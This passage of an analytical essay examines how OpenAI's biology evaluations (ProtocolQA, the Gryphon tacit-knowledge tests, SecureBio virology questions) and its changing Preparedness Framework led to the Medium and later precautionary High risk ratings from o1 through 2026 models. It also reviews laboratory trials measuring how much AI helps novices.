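Each question in the open-ended ProtocolQA still describes a faulty protocol and what happened when someone followed it, but the model has to write the correction itself. OpenAI gave the same questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Every model scored below the scientists' median and consensus scores.

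OpenAI lacked a clear failure in September, when o1-preview got 81% on the multiple-choice version and experts got about 79%. Without the choices, o1-preview's score fell by at least 39 percentage points and the experts' typical score fell by 37, although these were different experts. This result is therefore less clear a failure than it looks, because most of the drop reflects how much harder the test had become for everyone and is little evidence about o1-preview in particular.

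OpenAI changed the scoring at the same time, from consensus@32 to a single attempt. In the earlier example, a model that answered a question correctly 60% of the time got the point 87% of the time under consensus@32, but it would get the point only 60% of the time with a single attempt. The new method is fairer for comparing a model with an individual scientist, since the experts never had 32 attempts. It is less realistic for misuse, since a novice can ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers.

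If the models scored less than about 9 points below 42%, the shortfall could be due to chance. By the formula used above, that is the margin of error for a score near 42% on 108 questions, so a model exactly as good as the median expert could easily score anything from 33% to 51%. Some of this error cancels out if the experts answered the same questions, but their scores are estimates too. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two models that anyone can download and modify, gives the consensus on this test as 54% instead of 57%, with the same number of scientists and the same median score.

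Removing the choices also affected the rule-out inference, which works only if the test is easier than the dangerous task. The open-ended version imitates coaching better, because a novice whose experiment has failed doesn't have a list of possible fixes to choose from. But it is so hard that a typical scientist with a doctorate scored only 42%, and such scientists regularly teach beginners to do laboratory work. A score somewhat below 42% is therefore weak evidence that a model can't be a useful teacher.

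ProtocolQA is public and uses published protocols, so the models may have seen some of the material in training. That would have raised their scores, but they still fell short, which is one reason to take the failure seriously.

The BioLP-bench results are similar. OpenAI accurately wrote that its models "slightly underperform" the published expert average of 38.4%. By its figures, GPT-4o scored about 20%, so in a few months the best score had risen from roughly half the expert average to just below it. The experts were graduate students, and scientists with doctorates might have done better. Even so, a gap of two or three points is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability that people have.

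### A Low model that beat most experts

On the Gryphon test, all the models beat the median expert and none beat the expert consensus. Whether they passed therefore depends on whether the baseline is an individual specialist or a panel of specialists.

GPT-4o was among the models that passed by the first standard. OpenAI had rated it Low in August, meaning it was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and had scored it at 66.7% in September. In its 2025 card, OpenAI gave the 80th percentile score for experts with doctorates as 63%. If that figure comes from the same questions, GPT-4o outscored at least four out of five of those experts on a test of the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, despite its Low rating.

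OpenAI and Gryphon wrote the questions privately and never published them, so leaked answers can't explain this. One other explanation is that GPT-4o was more useful than its rating implied, which would fit the large boost novices seemed to get from it in the August trial. Another is that a high score on this test doesn't indicate much practical usefulness. On multiple-choice questions, a model only has to recognise the right answer, and the experts may each have known their own specialty well and guessed at the rest. A typical virologist can fail most questions about how to prepare and release a substance and still be very capable in a virology lab. If the second explanation is right, neither passing nor failing the test is strong evidence of how useful a model is in practice.

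The experts scored 80% when they pooled their answers, so it was possible to score somewhat higher than the models did. This eases Righetti's worry that errors in the answer key had put o1-preview's 69% close to the maximum.

By August 2025 OpenAI was using a baseline between the median and the consensus for at least one test, a new set of troubleshooting questions it had written from laboratory procedures unavailable online. It took the 80th-percentile expert's score as an "indicative threshold". GPT-4o would have narrowly passed the Gryphon test in 2024 by that standard. OpenAI had not published a threshold for that test at the time, so outsiders could not tell whether the Safety Advisory Group had judged the models against the median, the consensus or something else.

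The choice of test matters as much as the baseline. An outside reviewer of the 2025 work recommended that OpenAI stop using ProtocolQA in its thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that the test gave a "unique safety signal" and that removing it would leave a major gap. It treated ProtocolQA as a required part of the assessment. When a model passes most of the tests but fails a required one, that test can decide the rating, so any flaws in it make the rating less reliable.

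### Virology and unwritten knowledge

o1's clearest improvement over GPT-4o came on a test for which OpenAI gave no human score. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, for models that can interpret images as well as text. o1 scored 59%, 18 points above GPT-4o. With 350 questions, the margin of error on each score is about 5 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the gap.

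Without a baseline, a reader in December could not tell whether 59% was a beginner's score or a leading virologist's. In 2025 OpenAI gave the average human score as 40%, but it had updated the question set by then, so that figure isn't strictly comparable with o1's. If it is roughly right for the older version, GPT-4o did about as well as the average person who took the test, and o1 did much better. This test would then have been the strongest evidence of expert-level help among the troubleshooting tests in the December card, and it would have suggested the opposite of what ProtocolQA did.

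The 50 open-ended questions on tacit knowledge were based on problems that virologists and molecular biologists recruited by Gryphon had run into and solved in their careers. The experts concentrated on solutions that are not widely known. In principle, this is the best of the tests for a High rating, because it covers knowledge that a novice can't look up. The o1 models scored at least 11 points higher than GPT-4o but only slightly higher than o1-preview.

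OpenAI treated this test as "contextual" because it graded each answer against a single ideal one, so a model might get no credit for a different fix that would also have worked. With only 50 questions, a score around 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and an 11-point lead amounts to five or six questions. A human baseline would also be hard to interpret, because each question draws on one person's experience, and another expert of equal skill may never have encountered the problem.

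### What an expert's score implies about a novice

The median expert is a natural reference point for Medium because a model that knows more than a typical specialist about some part of the work can probably help that specialist, as the definition of Medium requires. On the Gryphon test, this reasoning supports o1's Medium rating, but it would also have justified rating GPT-4o Medium.

Neither the median nor the consensus baseline corresponds to High on the novice route. A model that scores below both could still enable a novice, because it only has to add enough to what the novice already has. Even perfect answers, though, may not help a novice who lacks the physical skill to use them.

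The novices' score is missing. Suppose that novices with the internet could solve 10% of the ProtocolQA problems, and that a model could solve 35%. The model would fall short of both expert baselines, but a novice who followed its advice might solve more than three times as many problems. If a project involved three such problems in a row, with one chance to fix each, the novice's chance of solving them all would rise from 0.1% to about 4%, compared with about 7% for the median expert. If novices with the internet could already solve 33%, the same model would add almost nothing.

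OpenAI could have collected this figure cheaply. It had already recruited 19 scientists to take ProtocolQA, and the questions are about ordinary laboratory protocols, so they don't raise the security problems that had made its GPT-4 trial so expensive. It could have run a small uplift trial by giving the test to two groups of students, one with the internet and the other with the internet and o1. Like the earlier trials, this would have measured only written answers, but it would have tested whether beginners can get the right answer from a model and recognise it, which none of the December tests did.

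### Looking for help with novel threats

A model can also reach High by helping an expert develop a novel threat. OpenAI had reported no test of this in September. For the December card, it brought in biosecurity and chemistry experts from Signature Science, a company that does national security work in the life sciences. They designed scenarios to test whether the pre-mitigation o1 could help create novel chemical or biological threats, and rated each scenario against the levels in OpenAI's framework.

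Of 34 scenarios, the experts rated 22 Medium and 12 Low, and none High or Critical. They found that o1 was good at pulling together published research on modifying and creating threats, but gave no significant uplift over existing resources in designing threats that were both novel and feasible.

This is the only evidence in the card aimed at the expert route, and it has real strengths. The experts used a version of the model without safety training and judged it directly against the definition that mattered, rather than through a quiz. It is also hard to think of a better method than judging the ideas on paper, because nobody could responsibly run a trial in which people build new weapons to see if they work.

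But the result rests entirely on expert opinion. The same group designed the scenarios and assessed them, and OpenAI did not say how many experts took part or how often they agreed. OpenAI also didn't describe a control group of experts working without the model, so the experts seem to have judged what was "beyond existing resources" from their own sense of what is already available. They also had to judge whether untested ideas were feasible, which is difficult when an idea is new, and a specialist might dismiss one that would work.

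The ratings are also a little puzzling, because OpenAI defined Medium as helping experts create a *known* threat, and the framework has no level for partial help with a novel one. The experts may have used Medium for scenarios in which o1 gave useful help with existing knowledge but nothing new. If so, the 22 of 34 scenarios rated Medium further support the finding that o1 helps experts, and the important result is that none was rated High.

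Zero out of 34 is only partly reassuring. If the scenarios were a random sample of what experts might try, a model that gave High-level help in 8% of cases would still have about a 6% chance of giving none in all 34. The result is stronger than this calculation suggests because the sample was not random, and skilled testers presumably chose the most promising lines of attack. But a real attacker would need only one success and could try more than 34 times.

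A parallel exercise shows how much such ratings can depend on who gives them. OpenAI trained nine specialists in radiological and nuclear weapons on the framework's risk levels, checked their understanding with a 20-question quiz, and had them hold 42 conversations with a pre-mitigation model. They still rated four conversations High, but other experts reviewed those four and lowered them all to Medium or Low. OpenAI sought a second opinion only when the first rating was High or above, so the review could correct false alarms but couldn't catch a conversation that the first expert rated too low. OpenAI did not describe any training, quiz or second review for the chemical and biological exercise.

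The final ratings for nuclear and radiological weapons were 32 Low and 10 Medium. OpenAI rated the area Low overall after noting that the post-mitigation model had refused all the prompts rated Medium or High, but it did not count safety training in the model's favor when it set the overall CBRN rating.

### "A lower bound for potential risks"

OpenAI devoted a section to its warning that the test results were only a lower bound, which it had not done in September. It said that longer runs and new ways of connecting a model to other software could reveal more ability, as could better prompts, further training and months of use. It added that some abilities are hard to test at all, because neither people nor models can easily grade the results.

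The card contains some evidence of how loose the lower bound could be. On one computer task, finding a file in a public database, o1 succeeded 83% of the time with one set-up and 17% of the time with another. (Neither figure is possible with the ten attempts OpenAI reported. They would fit five and one out of six.) METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested an earlier version of o1 on multi-step computer tasks. With a simple set-up, it did worse than a publicly available model, but with a slightly better set-up it matched people who had two hours for each task. METR thought that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, for example because o1 had used its tools incorrectly.

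Those were software tasks. Written biology questions give a model fewer ways to fail for irrelevant reasons, but the set-up can still matter. OpenAI did not mention giving o1 web access for the troubleshooting questions, though a novice at home would have a browser. By August 2025 it was running ProtocolQA and the virology test with a web browser and blocking sites that might contain the answers.

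OpenAI concluded from these limits that it should release its models gradually and monitor how people used them. This is sensible for many risks. Because o1 ran on OpenAI's own servers, the company could add safeguards or suspend a user if it saw signs of misuse. Mowshowitz doubted that this would achieve much, since someone who loses one account can open another, though he thought the measures were useful as obstacles. The larger problem is that the framework was supposed to settle whether a model was High before its release. If the tests can't establish the most a model can do, and OpenAI learns the rest by watching the public use it, a High model could be in public use before anyone knows it is High.

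A test can support a rating without proving an upper bound on a model's ability. If a model falls far short of experts despite serious efforts to draw out its best performance, its true ability is probably not much higher than its score. On the Gryphon test, BioLP-bench and the virology questions, o1 scored near or above individual experts' level, so even a modest underestimate could have affected the rating.

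### What the US and UK institutes found

The US and British AI safety institutes also tested o1 before its release and shared their initial findings with OpenAI. They published the findings on 18 December, 13 days after the release. According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the US National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology.

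The published biology results all come from US AISI, which used five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench. These were the multiple-choice versions of ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios, and questions about DNA and protein sequences, figures in research papers, and tables in research papers. US AISI and UK AISI reported that o1 seemed weaker than human experts on four of the five parts and about equal to them at reading tables. With software for handling DNA, o1 came close to the experts on sequence questions, and with a majority vote over 20 attempts it matched them on Cloning Scenarios.

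The US institute put o1 below the human experts on ProtocolQA, whereas in September OpenAI's o1-preview had scored slightly above the experts' published average on the same multiple-choice questions. The scoring probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI had taken a consensus of 32 attempts, while the institute used a majority vote only for Cloning Scenarios. The institute also raised the human baseline slightly. The experts had been allowed to skip questions, so it credited them with the score they would have got by guessing. Whether a model in the o1 family was at expert level on ProtocolQA therefore depended on choices like these, even before OpenAI removed the answer options.

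In another version of the test, without the software, the institute let the models skip questions too. They generally answered fewer than the human experts, and were still wrong more often on those they answered. This could be a serious drawback for a novice, who is less likely than an expert to notice a confident wrong answer and may spend weeks following it.

US AISI and UK AISI found o1 about as good at biology as the best of the other models they tested, which were o1-preview, GPT-4o and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This suggests that o1's release didn't add much to the biology skills people could already get from other models. The comparison doesn't help place o1 on OpenAI's scale, which rates a model by what it enables people to do, even if a competitor's model can do the same.

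US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to take their results as a sign that o1 was safe or ready for release. They thought multiple-choice tests were most informative when a model knew much less than trained experts. Once a model reached the experts' level, they wrote, researchers needed other methods to learn whether it would help people succeed in a laboratory. The institutes had tested a version of o1 without all of its safeguards, which suits a test of ability, but it had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. They worked around these faults but noted that a version better tuned for using tools might do better on many of the tests.

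The UK institute ran its own tests and chose not to publish its biology results. OpenAI received the institutes' initial findings before the release but left their evaluations out of its system card, so outsiders had to judge the Medium rating without the UK results.

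## 2025 and 2026: how OpenAI moved from Medium to High

OpenAI first treated a model as High for biological risk in July 2025, seven months after it released o1 with a Medium rating. No trial had shown that novices succeed with the model's help, and the model had not reached a score that OpenAI had set as the threshold for High. OpenAI said it was acting as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. By then its statements about novices had changed a good deal, more than its models' scores had.

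### From "do not enable" to "on the cusp"

OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January and rated it Medium. OpenAI repeated its statement about o1 and non-experts but added the word "yet", writing that the models "cannot yet replace" the hands-on skills.

Seven biology experts used o3-mini for a week, and all of them found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. OpenAI again reported the experts' impressions without scores or a comparison group.

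The o3-mini results also help in judging o1. On the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, the released o3-mini scored 23%, which OpenAI described as similar to o1 and o1-preview. The median expert scored 42%, so the o1 models probably fell almost 20 points short, about twice the margin of error. They clearly failed this test, although passing it may be harder than coaching a novice.

OpenAI next rated deep research, a version of the larger model o3 that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI rated it Medium again in the *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, but the summary no longer stated that the models do not enable non-experts to create biological threats. Instead, OpenAI wrote that several of its biology tests indicated that its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected them to cross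 the High threshold "in the near future".

OpenAI did not name the tests that led it to this view. All six tests in its biology table measured the model working alone, and some of the scores were barely higher than o1's. Deep research's best scores were 62% on the virology questions and 28% on ProtocolQA, compared with 59% and about 23% for o1, and chance could explain either difference.

Progress was clearer on other tests. The new models beat the expert average on BioLP-bench, which o1 had fallen just short of. A version of deep research without safety training also scored above 20% on all five stages of the long-form questions, including ideation, where o1-preview had done poorly. But OpenAI thought the long-form questions were close to saturation, meaning that models were becoming too good for their scores to show differences between them.

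These gains seem too small to turn a model that cannot help novices into one that nearly can. More likely, o1 was already fairly close to the line. A model that "does not enable" novices can also be "on the cusp of enabling" them, but someone who read only that o1 "does not enable" them would not have guessed it was so close.

### The April 2025 definition of High

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. A model is now High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI made three changes that affect how the 2024 evidence would count:

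- High no longer has an expert route. Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat now makes a model Critical, so an exercise like the one in which specialists looked for novel threats with o1 would be evidence about Critical.
- The novice route covers only known threats. The 2023 definition did not have this limit.
- The comparison is with the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. The 2023 definition of High did not specify a baseline.

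The third change matters most for measuring uplift. If 1% of novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, and each of five successive models raised the success rate by 2 percentage points, a trial comparing each model with the one before it would find an uplift of 2 points every time, which might never seem meaningful. A comparison with 2021 would find 10 points by the fifth model. The fixed baseline shows the total uplift from gradual progress, but it makes a trial harder to design because a control group using today's internet will come across AI-written answers.

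OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This was true in that neither level had required the company to do anything. Under the new framework, o1 would be classed only as below High, and its rating would no longer show that it could help experts.

The framework divides the evidence into two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests that OpenAI says measure proxies for a dangerous capability. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have the capability. OpenAI runs these tests on every new model the framework covers. "Deep dives" check the automated results by other means, such as consulting experts, having them probe the model, or running wet-lab studies.

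OpenAI does not require an uplift trial for any rating. If a model stays under the thresholds on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude without a deep dive that it is below High. If the group wants more evidence, it can request a deep dive, but a laboratory study is only one form that can take. The final decision is a "holistic judgment", as it was in 2024.

OpenAI relied on automated tests because it now releases models more often, and it planned periodic deep dives to validate the tests. This resembles the Carnegie Endowment's proposal to calibrate inexpensive tests against an occasional very hard trial. The framework aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", which means they should catch nearly all dangerous models, but it does not specify how OpenAI would check this. Without a laboratory study of novices for comparison, the advisory group would still be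 making the rule-out inference that Righetti had criticised.

The first models under the new rules were o3 and o4-mini, released the next day. The advisory group decided that neither reached High, but OpenAI (2025) repeated its warning that its models were on the cusp of doing so. One research version of o3, which had a web browser and did not refuse dangerous requests, scored 43% on ProtocolQA, narrowly beating the median expert. In July, after doing more to exclude answers that the model might have found online, OpenAI reported a lower score for it, below the expert median.

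### ChatGPT agent: High as a precaution

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July 2025, combined deep research with the ability to operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI would "treat this launch as High capability" and apply the required safeguards. OpenAI based the decision on an incremental improvement over models that were already close to the High threshold. It argued that "each recent increase in capability may appear minor" but that enough of them together could take a model over the threshold.

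The model improved little or not at all on most of OpenAI's own biology tests. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a commentary on the release, described the model's performance as similar to o3's. The model had the highest score yet on ProtocolQA but was still below the median expert. It did no better than earlier models on the virology questions, and it did not reach the experts' consensus score of 80% on the Gryphon test of tacit knowledge.

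ChatGPT agent's advantage was in finding and combining information from many sources. Staff at SecureBio, which had supplied the virology questions, gave it ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature. It got four right, while o3 had averaged 1.5. If ChatGPT agent had been no better than o3, it would have had about a 5% chance of getting at least four. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually failed, which would favour almost any model with different weaknesses. But the staff's other work supports the result. Two virologists spent about ten hours with the model and found it better than earlier ones at citing obscure publications and able to handle longer, more complex requests.

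OpenAI also asked seven experts to use a version of the model without refusals for three to five hours each and estimate how much it would help different kinds of people. They thought it would help graduate students and researchers from other fields the most, if they already had laboratory experience and judgment. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills, and the model made mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced user by months. The experts thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice.

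Their opinion about undergraduates is close to the finding that had kept o1 at Medium. They were guessing how other people would perform, without having watched any of them try. OpenAI's assessment of the model's capabilities did not include a controlled trial that could have tested this guess.

OpenAI's Boaz Barak wrote in a social media post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that the company could not say for sure that the model would enable a novice to cause biological harm, but that releasing it without the safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". These included refusing suspicious requests and flagging some for expert review. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, praised the decision as the kind of precaution other developers should copy.

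### GPT-5: High to prepare for later models

Three weeks later OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, for a somewhat different reason. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model "remains on the cusp" of High capability, and OpenAI treated it as High mainly to ensure "organizational readiness" for future updates that might be more capable.

SecureBio also tested GPT-5 and found it broadly similar to o3. On a demanding virology test, GPT-5 scored 41% and o3 scored 42%, while human experts averaged 23% on questions matched to their own specialties. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's new set of questions about unpublished laboratory procedures, GPT-5 scored one point higher than o3. OpenAI was therefore treating GPT-5 as High even though it was about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in April.

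The table shows how the ratings changed alongside the ProtocolQA scores, with the experts' median at 42% and their consensus at 54%.

| Model | Rating | OpenAI's view of help for novices | Best reported ProtocolQA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Medium | Does not enable them | 23% |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Medium | On the cusp | 28% |
| o3, April 2025 | Below High | On the cusp | 43%, later revised to below 42% |
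| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Treated as High | No definitive evidence | Below 42%, but the highest so far |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Treated as High | Still on the cusp | Below 42%, and below ChatGPT agent |

The scores rose over the period, but they cannot explain which models OpenAI treated as High. OpenAI placed o3 below High while believing that one version had beaten the median expert, then treated the next two models as High although neither had done so. OpenAI's stated reasons explain the sequence better. It thought small gains were adding up, and it wanted its safeguards in place before it was certain it needed them.

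### Who had to prove what

The same gap in evidence led OpenAI to opposite ratings in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it had no proof that o1 enabled novices to create biological threats, and it reported as a finding that o1 did not. In July 2025 it also had no proof that ChatGPT agent enabled them to do so, but it treated the model as High.

This could be reasonable. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a model really is High. Releasing a High model without safeguards does an expected harm *L*, and putting safeguards on a model that doesn't need them costs *C*. For simplicity, assume that the safeguards work. Treating the model as High is then the better choice when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or:

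*p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*)

If the harm is 20 times the cost, the company should act whenever the probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. In the imaginary example described earlier, a model that failed the good test had a 3% chance of being High, so the company could release it without the extra safeguards. A model that failed the poor test had a 15% chance, so the company should treat it as High even though it probably isn't. With poor tests, a cautious company will treat many models as High that aren't.

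By July 2025 the models had improved, so *p* was presumably higher, and the cost of caution had probably fallen. If OpenAI had rated o1-preview High in September 2024, it would have had to delay the release until it had suitable safeguards. It strengthened its protections that December, and in February and April 2025 it wrote that it was "intensifying" its investment in them. By July much of that work was done. Halving the cost in the example lowers the probability at which the company should act to about 2.4%.

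So OpenAI could have been right both to release o1 as Medium and to treat ChatGPT agent as High. The formula can't be used to check either decision, because OpenAI did not publish a probability or an estimate of the consequences for either model. But it does show a fault in how OpenAI presented the o1 decision. A company can release a model despite a small chance that it is High, but that is different from finding that the model does not enable novices. OpenAI could have admitted its uncertainty in 2024, as it did in 2025.

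A drawback of the precautionary approach is that outsiders can no longer read a High rating as a claim about what novices can do. The rating may mean that the model enables them, that it might do so, or that OpenAI expects its successor to. OpenAI keeps some of this distinction by saying that it is "treating" a model as High, rather than that it has found the model to be High.

### A failed test that no longer kept a model below High

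When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it was still treating its models as High in biology and still using ProtocolQA. GPT-5.5, like the other models OpenAI compared, scored below the experts' consensus score of 54% on that test. OpenAI did not mention the median of 42% this time.

In December 2024, o1's below-expert score on ProtocolQA was one of the better reasons for thinking that the model was not High. In August 2025, the month it released GPT-5, OpenAI defended the test as a required part of its assessment. Yet by 2026, scoring below the experts made no difference to the rating. OpenAI may have required a model to pass the test before *concluding* that it was High, but not before *treating* it as High, in which case a low score showed only that the case for High was incomplete.

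It may also be impossible to score much higher on this test. Even the experts' consensus reached only 54%, so some questions may have more than one good answer, or an answer that few people would think of. A model could then troubleshoot very well and still miss the consensus.

Other tests gave different results for GPT-5.5. SecureBio found that it outscored every human expert on tests of specialised biological knowledge. GPT-5.5 Pro, a more powerful setting, scored 82% on the Gryphon test, passing the expert consensus, which none of the models in the o1 card had done. In July 2026, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's next flagship also outscored every expert on each of its knowledge tests. Whether a 2026 model appeared to be at expert level therefore depended on the test, and none of the tests involved a novice.

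By then, OpenAI was publishing some of its thresholds alongside the results, which let outsiders see what would have changed its mind. It had not done this for o1's biology tests. For a set of biochemistry questions, it had planned to investigate further if a model scored 30 points higher than its predecessor, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.4 points higher. For two tests of biological design, it set thresholds of 50% and 80%, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% and 14%.

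The 30-point rule, though, can miss minor gains that add up, a problem OpenAI itself had warned about in July 2025. Three models in a row could each gain 20 points without triggering an investigation. The rule matters less while OpenAI is already treating every model in the series as High, but a similar rule would have been a poor way to notice that models were approaching High.

None of the seven biology tests that OpenAI listed for GPT-5.5 had people use the model to complete a task, and OpenAI's biology section did not report a controlled trial. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested whether the model could help biology experts, and found no broad increase in dangerous biological capability over GPT-5. SecureBio's main remaining concern was that the model might help experts with sophisticated planning. Under the 2023 framework, evidence about help to experts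 would have been most relevant to the Medium level, which no longer exists.

OpenAI has since applied High to less powerful models as well. In May 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) extended it to one of the faster Instant models for the first time. Two months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applied it to all three models in a new family, including the cheapest. GPT-6 Astra, the next flagship, followed in September and was OpenAI's first model to reach Critical, but for cybersecurity. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven most important things to know about the launch's safety, none of which is about biology.

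## 2025 and 2026: what laboratory trials showed about the proxies

When OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025, 153 beginners were three weeks into a laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. OpenAI had not reported a trial of this kind for any of its models. Hong and colleagues tested whether models that did well on biology questions would also help people with almost no laboratory experience. Luca Righetti, one of the two senior authors, had called for such a trial the year before.

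### Eight weeks at the bench

The trial consisted of 39 sessions of four hours each. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and the other 77 to use the internet plus any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, with the safety classifiers switched off. OpenAI's o3 was available from the start and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Everyone took a four-hour course in using language models before learning which group they were in.

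The five tasks modelled the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the materials were harmless and the tasks did not form a single project. Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

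The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Five people completed all three with the internet alone, and four did so with the models.

| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (preliminary) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
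| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

(Hong and colleagues published ratios and differences for every task. The success rates for pipetting, cloning, virus production and RNA measurement follow from those.)

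None of these differences was statistically significant, though the one for cell culture came close. People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% with models and 63% without, a significant difference. But the researchers didn't correct for making several comparisons, although OpenAI had in the GPT-4 trial, and dropping people who attended less can upset the balance that random assignment creates. The cell culture result is probably real but could be due to chance.

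Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the group with models was ahead on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people attempted all the steps and had to pass the earlier ones to reach the later ones. In a statistical analysis that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

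The trial was easier than a real attempt in some respects and harder in others. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory or obtain materials, and the cloning task was simpler than real cloning often is. But they could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had to stop after eight weeks.

### What an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 leaves open

The researchers designed the trial to detect a rise from 19% to 40% in the share of participants completing the core tasks. Far fewer people in both groups completed them than expected, so the trial had much less statistical power than intended. The researchers later calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

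After seeing the main results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. If a novice with only the internet had a 10% chance of succeeding at a task, the best estimate with AI would be 14%, but anything from 7% to 26% would be reasonably compatible with the results.

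The interval does not show that the models helped, because it includes 1, which would mean they had no effect, and values below 1, which would mean they were a hindrance. Under the statistical model, the probability that they helped was about 86%.

The result doesn't exclude a large effect either. Hong and colleagues thought the upper end of the interval probably ruled out anything above a 2.6-fold increase, which is fair. But they had designed the trial to detect a rise from 19% to 40%, and that relative increase, 2.1-fold, is still inside the interval. If the uncertainty is spread roughly evenly on a ratio scale, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the models more than doubled success on a typical task.

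The absolute figures are more reassuring. For the core tasks, the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 10 percentage points worse with the models to 7 points better. The upper end is far below the 22-point gain that the researchers had planned for. A model could have doubled the 6.6% success rate, and nearly nine in ten novices would still have failed.

That is more reassuring if the worry is one particular novice than if it is thousands of novices trying. OpenAI's definition of High refers to a model that "enables" people with basic training, but does not specify which case it means.

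### The Los Alamos study tested o1

A much smaller study used o1 itself. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, published in December 2025, Ethan Romero-Severson and three colleagues at Los Alamos reported on ten of the laboratory's employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The researchers randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and five to use only the internet. Each person had two attempts at making common laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a process that takes about three days.

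This is almost certainly the evaluation that OpenAI and Los Alamos announced in July 2024, though the paper does not mention the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* (2024) described a first experiment in which engineered bacteria would produce insulin. Nick Generous, a co-author of the paper, spoke for Los Alamos in the announcement, and the paper's acknowledgments include Tejal Patwardhan, who had discussed the project with Axios for OpenAI. In its summary of the insulin study, Los Alamos calls it a collaboration for which OpenAI provided the models.

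OpenAI had originally planned to test GPT-4o, including its voice and camera features, with both experts and novices. In early trials, volunteers found these features distracting and went back to reading text. The model's instructions also repeatedly told them to press red buttons on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to o1, which seemed to fix the button errors, and they didn't recruit any experts.

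On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. A laboratory test then confirmed that the bacteria had made the right product for three people with o1 and two without. In each group, one person had apparently done everything right but had no detectable product.

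These numbers are too small to show anything about the size of the effect. If five of the ten people would have succeeded with or without o1, chance would put at least three of them in the o1 group half the time. Even if all five people with o1 had made the product, the difference from two out of five would not have been significant at the 5% level.

Staff also helped participants in both groups when they got stuck, so the study did not measure what novices can do unaided. It is also unclear how much of the AI help came from o1, because the researchers encouraged people to use ChatGPT's "deep research" mode, which OpenAI had built on the stronger o3. Some participants complained that the answers were so long that reading them slowed their work.

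Romero-Severson and his colleagues concluded that their results were consistent with uplift and that uplift can be measured in a laboratory. They treated the study as a pilot and made no stronger claim. The study is the only one of these trials to use the model whose rating was in dispute, and it came out a year after OpenAI released that model.

### Specialist-level scores on paper

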